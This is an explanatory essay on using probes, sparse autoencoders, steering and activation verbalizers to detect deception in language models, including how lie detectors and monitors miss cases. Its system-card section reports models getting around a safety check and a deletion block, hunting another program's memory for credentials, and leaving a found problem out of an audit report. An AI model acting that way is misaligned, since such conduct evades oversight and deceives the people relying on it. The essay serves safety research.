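| The information is present | The model's activations differ between deceptive and honest messages | The latent separates new deceptive and honest messages that are alike in topic and wording |
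| The model uses the information | The message depends partly on the latent | Changing the latent changes the message, and changing random directions by the same amount doesn't |
| The label fits in this context | The latent is active because the message is deceptive, not because the customer mentioned fraud | Tests on this kind of message, including honest replies to customers who mention fraud |
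| The model has a belief or goal | The model represents the refund as not sent, and aims to make the customer think it was | The model's actions change in the right way when researchers change what it is told about the refund and the customer |

The label makes it easy to go from "the activations contain information about deception" to "the model is trying to deceive someone", but the second claim needs much more evidence.

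### Information and use

A probe that works on new examples shows that the activations contain enough information to tell those examples apart, but the model may not have worked out the answer itself. If the activations after "37 + 15 = 52" contained only the three numbers, a large enough probe could learn to add the first two and compare the result with the third. It would then sort correct sums from incorrect ones, even though the model had never checked any.

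*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives another reason to use simple probes. Lee and Kondor prove that two models with identical outputs can store the same information in different coordinates at their final layer, so a type of probe that can find a property in one model should also be able to find it in the other. The only types that meet this requirement and have limited capacity are polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case.

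But linear probes can miss information that is in the activations. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and another number does the same for the verb. The subject and verb agree when the product of the two numbers is 1. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers, so it does no better than chance, while a probe that can multiply them makes no mistakes. On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor found that adding products to the probe's inputs raised the AUROC by 0.17 to 0.20 in Pythia models.

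To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations that carry it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers connects this to a debate about what gives a mental state its content. Some philosophers think a state represents cats because it carries information about cats, and others think it does so because of how the system uses it. Chalmers notes that few people now expect either answer to be enough alone. Probes mainly supply evidence about information, and interventions add evidence about use. His example is a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could tell from the activations whether a square held a black tile. When the researchers changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network's moves became more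 suitable for a board with a white tile there.

An intervention can show that a feature matters without showing that it matters only for the concept in its label. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with about 383,000 artificial sentences, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). Generating the sentences themselves let them control how strongly any two of these concepts were correlated. They trained SAEs and probes on the activations of two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

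Most latents responded to only one of the four concepts, but a detector for a concept kept improving noticeably until it used at least ten latents. Steering a latent that responded to only one concept, such as tense, generally changed several concepts, even when the SAE's training data had no correlations between them. The researchers chose which latents to steer by their estimated effect on the target concept, so they hadn't just picked latents that detect a concept without influencing it.

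Mueller and colleagues also found that the latents acted on separate parts of the activation space, which makes the result more surprising. Steering one latent can still affect another's concept if a later layer combines the two. In a made-up example, the first number in the activations stands for past tense and the second for positive sentiment, and a later layer sets the mood of the next sentence to the second number plus half the first. Adding 2 to the first number then puts the text in the past tense and also makes it more cheerful by 1, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

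Correlations in the training data cause a different problem. Most methods, including probes, became worse at telling two concepts apart once their correlation was above 0.5. If most of the deceptive examples used to train a deception probe were about money, the probe would probably respond partly to money.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts active in a model, from propositional interpretability, which identifies the propositions the model represents and its attitude towards them. Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers knew which one the model represented, it could be a goal, a belief, a probability estimate or a supposition made for the sake of argument.

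Deception involves at least two of these. The customer-service model would have to represent the refund as not sent (roughly a belief) and aim to make the customer think it was sent (a goal). If the model had mistakenly represented the refund as sent, its message would be false but not deceptive. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires.

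To get from concepts to propositions, researchers need to know which concepts belong together, because "Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru" contains the same concepts as "Greg lives in Peru and Ana lives in Italy". Chalmers describes a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues that uses one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. The method can output "Greg lives in Italy" as a complete proposition, but it needs probes built for each type of statement and doesn't detect goals.

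Chalmers's rough principle for goals is that a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This suggests a way to test whether the customer-service model promises refunds in order to prevent complaints. The test is to add an instruction saying that a particular customer always complains after being promised a refund. If the model is trying to prevent complaints, it should stop promising refunds to that customer. If it promises refunds only because customer-service replies usually do, the instruction should make little difference.

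A belief should also affect what the model writes in more than one context. The edit that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin partly passes this test, because it also changed what the model wrote about nearby landmarks. But Chalmers points out that such edits work in only one direction. After an edit that places the tower in Rome, the model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This is a reason to hesitate before calling the result a belief.

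Some features may not stand for concepts at all. Chalmers gives the example of a latent for sycophancy. People can flatter others without thinking about flattery, and a model could agree with a user's mistake without representing its answer as sycophantic. The latent might track a disposition of the model rather than anything the model represents, so its firing isn't enough evidence that the model intends to flatter.

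None of this requires settling whether models have minds. Chalmers suggests speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has: it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. This avoids an argument about consciousness but makes "the model has a goal" a weaker claim. A thermostat won't find another way to heat the room if someone disconnects the boiler. Researchers who attribute a goal to a model should therefore say how flexibly they expect the model to pursue it.

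### What a detector misses if it assumes one kind of lie

Assuming that a concept has one feature can lead to serious errors even when the detector looks good overall. Truth probes, for instance, transferred well between several types of statement but poorly to sycophantic lies. As an invented example, suppose a lie detector has the same weakness, and a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are ordinary lies and 10 are sycophantic ones. The detector catches 36 of the ordinary lies but only 1 of the sycophantic ones, and it wrongly flags 19 of the 950 honest answers.

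| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lies | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Sycophantic lies | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Honest answers | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All answers | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 36 of the 40 ordinary lies but only 1 of the 10 sycophantic ones, which makes 37 of 50 overall, or 74%. That overall rate depends on how common each kind of lie is. If 10 of the lies were ordinary and 40 were sycophantic, the same detector would catch only 13 of 50. If researchers had tested it only on ordinary lies, they would have reported 90%.

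This is easy to improve once researchers know that sycophantic lies are a separate case. A second detector that caught 90% of them, again with 2% false alarms, would raise the total to at least 45 of 50 but add up to 19 false alarms. Williams and colleagues argue that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on what researchers want to do, so they shouldn't look for one true division. That seems right here, since a single truth direction may be enough for studying how models store facts but not for catching every lie.

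In the table, lies make up 5% of all answers, 66% of flagged answers and 1.4% of unflagged ones, so an answer is less likely to be a lie if the detector does not flag it. Almost all of this drop comes from ordinary lies, which make up 4% of all answers but only 0.4% of unflagged ones. Sycophantic lies make up 1% of all answers and 0.95% of unflagged ones, so the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that an answer is free of them.

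A detector's silence is usually weaker evidence than a signal because it is harder to estimate how often the detector misses lies than how often it raises false alarms. Researchers can estimate the false alarm rate from ordinary text, which is plentiful. To estimate how many lies are missed, they need examples of every way the model might lie, including ways nobody has thought of. A signal also gives them a particular answer to investigate.

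A detector can fail to fire for several reasons even when the information is present. A more specific latent may have absorbed the case, or the information may take a form that a linear probe can't read, like the product in the agreement example. Lee and Kondor describe directions that are invisible to a whole set of probes. For example, if every probe reads only the first number of an activation, none can distinguish (1, 0) from (1, 5). In one experiment, they transferred safety monitors from one model to another without labeled data from the second, using a method that reveals such gaps.

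When a feature does not fire, we can conclude even less about what the model has stored. Chalmers separates attitudes that are active at the moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from those that are merely available, which it would encode in its weights. A person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. Similarly, a feature for some dangerous plan could stay inactive for a million conversations because nothing in them made the plan relevant.

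### Finding concepts or detecting them

SAEs are most useful when researchers don't yet know which concept to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that this explains why SAEs have done badly in some studies and well in others.

SAEs did badly when researchers chose the concept in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations with probes on an SAE's latents in 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The latents gave no advantage, even when there were few labeled examples or some labels were wrong. In a test by Wu and colleagues, at least four simpler methods detected 500 concepts better than an SAE. Prompting and further training were also better than an SAE at making a model mention a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

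SAEs did well when the task was to discover which concepts mattered. Movva and colleagues trained one on news headlines and got latents for protests, economic inequality, cats and many other subjects. They could then look for the latents that predicted how much attention a headline got, without having to guess the subjects beforehand.

Peng and colleagues explain the failures partly by noting that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activations. A probe on the original activations therefore has at least as much information to use. Mueller and colleagues also found that probes recovered known concepts much better than SAEs did. The case for using SAEs for discovery rests mainly on two lines of work, so it is less well established than the case against using them for detection.

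The two uses can follow one another. Researchers might find one SAE latent for false claims about products and another for agreeing with a user's mistakes, which would suggest two kinds of lie to worry about. They could then collect examples of each kind and train separate probes. Finding the latents wouldn't by itself show that either label is right.

### Features in safety audits

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how a developer uses features in practice. Anthropic presented these methods as an experiment in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners, described monitoring on a much larger scale:

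1. Choose a list of concepts, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (scoring well on a task in an unintended way), and find SAE latents for each by comparing contrasting texts.
2. Sample transcripts from the model's training at intervals, and record the highest value that each latent reaches in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if this value falls in the top 1% by the standard of a reference set.
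4. Sort the flagged transcripts into groups with the help of a Claude model, and discard groups where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason.
5. Read the most worrying transcripts.

Some flags had uninteresting causes, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. In such cases the label fits the text, but the model isn't deceiving anyone. Step 3 also produces many flags if the list of latents is long. If 50 independent latents each pass their threshold on 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts would be flagged at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A flag is therefore only a reason to read the transcript.

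Anthropic was more careful in some of its interpretations than in others. In one transcript, the model had to delete files but had no tool for doing so, so it emptied them instead. A latent labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated, and the card describes the model as representing what it did as morally wrong. An active latent isn't enough to establish that the model had this attitude, because the latent might activate whenever somebody is about to do less than they were asked.

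In another transcript, a safety check stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way around it. Latents for policy violations and secrecy activated. This time Anthropic concluded only that they tracked the model getting around a check, not that the model thought this was wrong. Other evidence from the activations suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again made the stronger kind of claim, writing that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it carries out certain reckless actions.

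In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed and searched another program's memory for them, while a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic steered this latent down, the model did the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic steered it up moderately, the model also stopped searching, but it called the task unsafe and refused to do it. In some other settings, moderate upward steering made the bad action more common, and stronger steering led to refusals.

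So the model does use the latent, but a higher value doesn't simply mean more unsafe behavior. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the idea of the action and a negative connotation, and that the connotation has the stronger effect at high values. In support, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the latent were all for negative, agitated emotions. But the top three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so less than 2% of each one's squared length lies along the latent. The steering results are better evidence for the suggestion.

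Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of the model and found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training. Researchers who have tested a label on one version therefore need to test it again on the next.

### Models that describe activations

Some of this evidence came from an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. These descriptions look like the propositions that Chalmers wants, because they can include "not", "I" or "maybe", words that a latent's label usually lacks.

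Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) relies heavily on these descriptions. A Claude model examined transcripts that other checks had already flagged, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, and looked for differences between the descriptions and what the model had written. In one case, Opus 5 wrote while auditing expenses that it would mention an overlap between two charges. The descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader, and the final report left out the overlap.

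When Opus 5 wrote notes for its own later sessions, the verbalizer's descriptions often mentioned "self-preservation". Anthropic pointed out that these descriptions were in the third person, as one might describe a document, and didn't express a desire to survive. This applies Chalmers's distinction between a concept and a goal, but it relies on the verbalizer getting the grammar right.

Anthropic warns that verbalizers may make up details. In one case, Opus 5 got around a block on deleting data, and the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had approved. Opus 5 may have believed this, but people usually approve a deletion before it happens, so the verbalizer could also have guessed at an approval because it fits the action.

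Comparing methods has helped only a little so far. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe for whether the model represents itself as being in a test, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Comparing tests with ordinary use was more encouraging: signs that the model represented its situation as a test appeared in 7.6% of turns in simulated audits, but the verbalizer found them in only about 0.3% of 2,700 turns from everyday coding sessions. Anthropic cautions that false alarms may be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

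Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a way that an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, can learn to ignore those activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to play a guessing game in which each copy has a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gives hints without saying it. They then trained other copies as oracles to answer questions about the players' activations.

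One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" player to be the best at reading "leaf". It was the worst. For players trained only on the game and willing to give hints, oracles named the secret word this often:

| Whose activations the oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, which has no secret word | 94% | 99% |
| A player with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
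| A player with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

A probe could still find the word "leaf" inside the oracle, so the information reached the oracle but didn't appear in its answer. One possible explanation is that "leaf" was in the background of every training example but hardly ever part of the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

The experiment covered one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for players that refused to give hints. Anthropic also trains its verbalizers by a different method, so they may not have this problem. But it trained its verbalizer for Mythos Preview from an earlier version of the same model. If something is present in nearly all of that model's activations, such as a habit or a standing goal, the verbalizer might fail to mention it for the same reason. Researchers can test for this by planting a secret and checking whether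 the verbalizer reports it.

### Checks before trusting a label

For the "deception" latent in the refund example, an engineer could run the following checks.

1. Try new contexts. The latent should respond to deception in customer emails, in code comments and in long conversations, and to lies of several kinds, with a separate score for each. Small samples aren't enough. A detector that catches all 30 sycophantic lies in a test could still be missing about 10% of them.
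2. Try negative cases that resemble the real thing. These include honest messages about fraud, fiction with a liar in it, a sincere mistake, and a sentence such as "I won't deceive you". If the latent is as active on these as on real deception, "mentions deception" is a better label.
3. Repeat the search with another random seed or another method. A latent that disappears with a new seed may be an accident of the SAE's training, though one that reappears can still have gaps. The second method should also be able to fail in different ways. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier Anthropic report, complains that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions.
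4. Intervene in both directions and at several strengths. The "unsafe code" latent would have been easy to misread if Anthropic had only pushed it down. The engineer should also push random directions by the same amount, and measure things that the label doesn't mention, such as tone and topic, to see whether the latent changes those too.
5. Write a label that includes the tested range. Instead of "deception", it might read: "Active on false factual claims in English customer emails. Catches 90% of these with 2% false alarms, and 10% of sycophantic lies. Not tested on code, other languages or later versions of the model."
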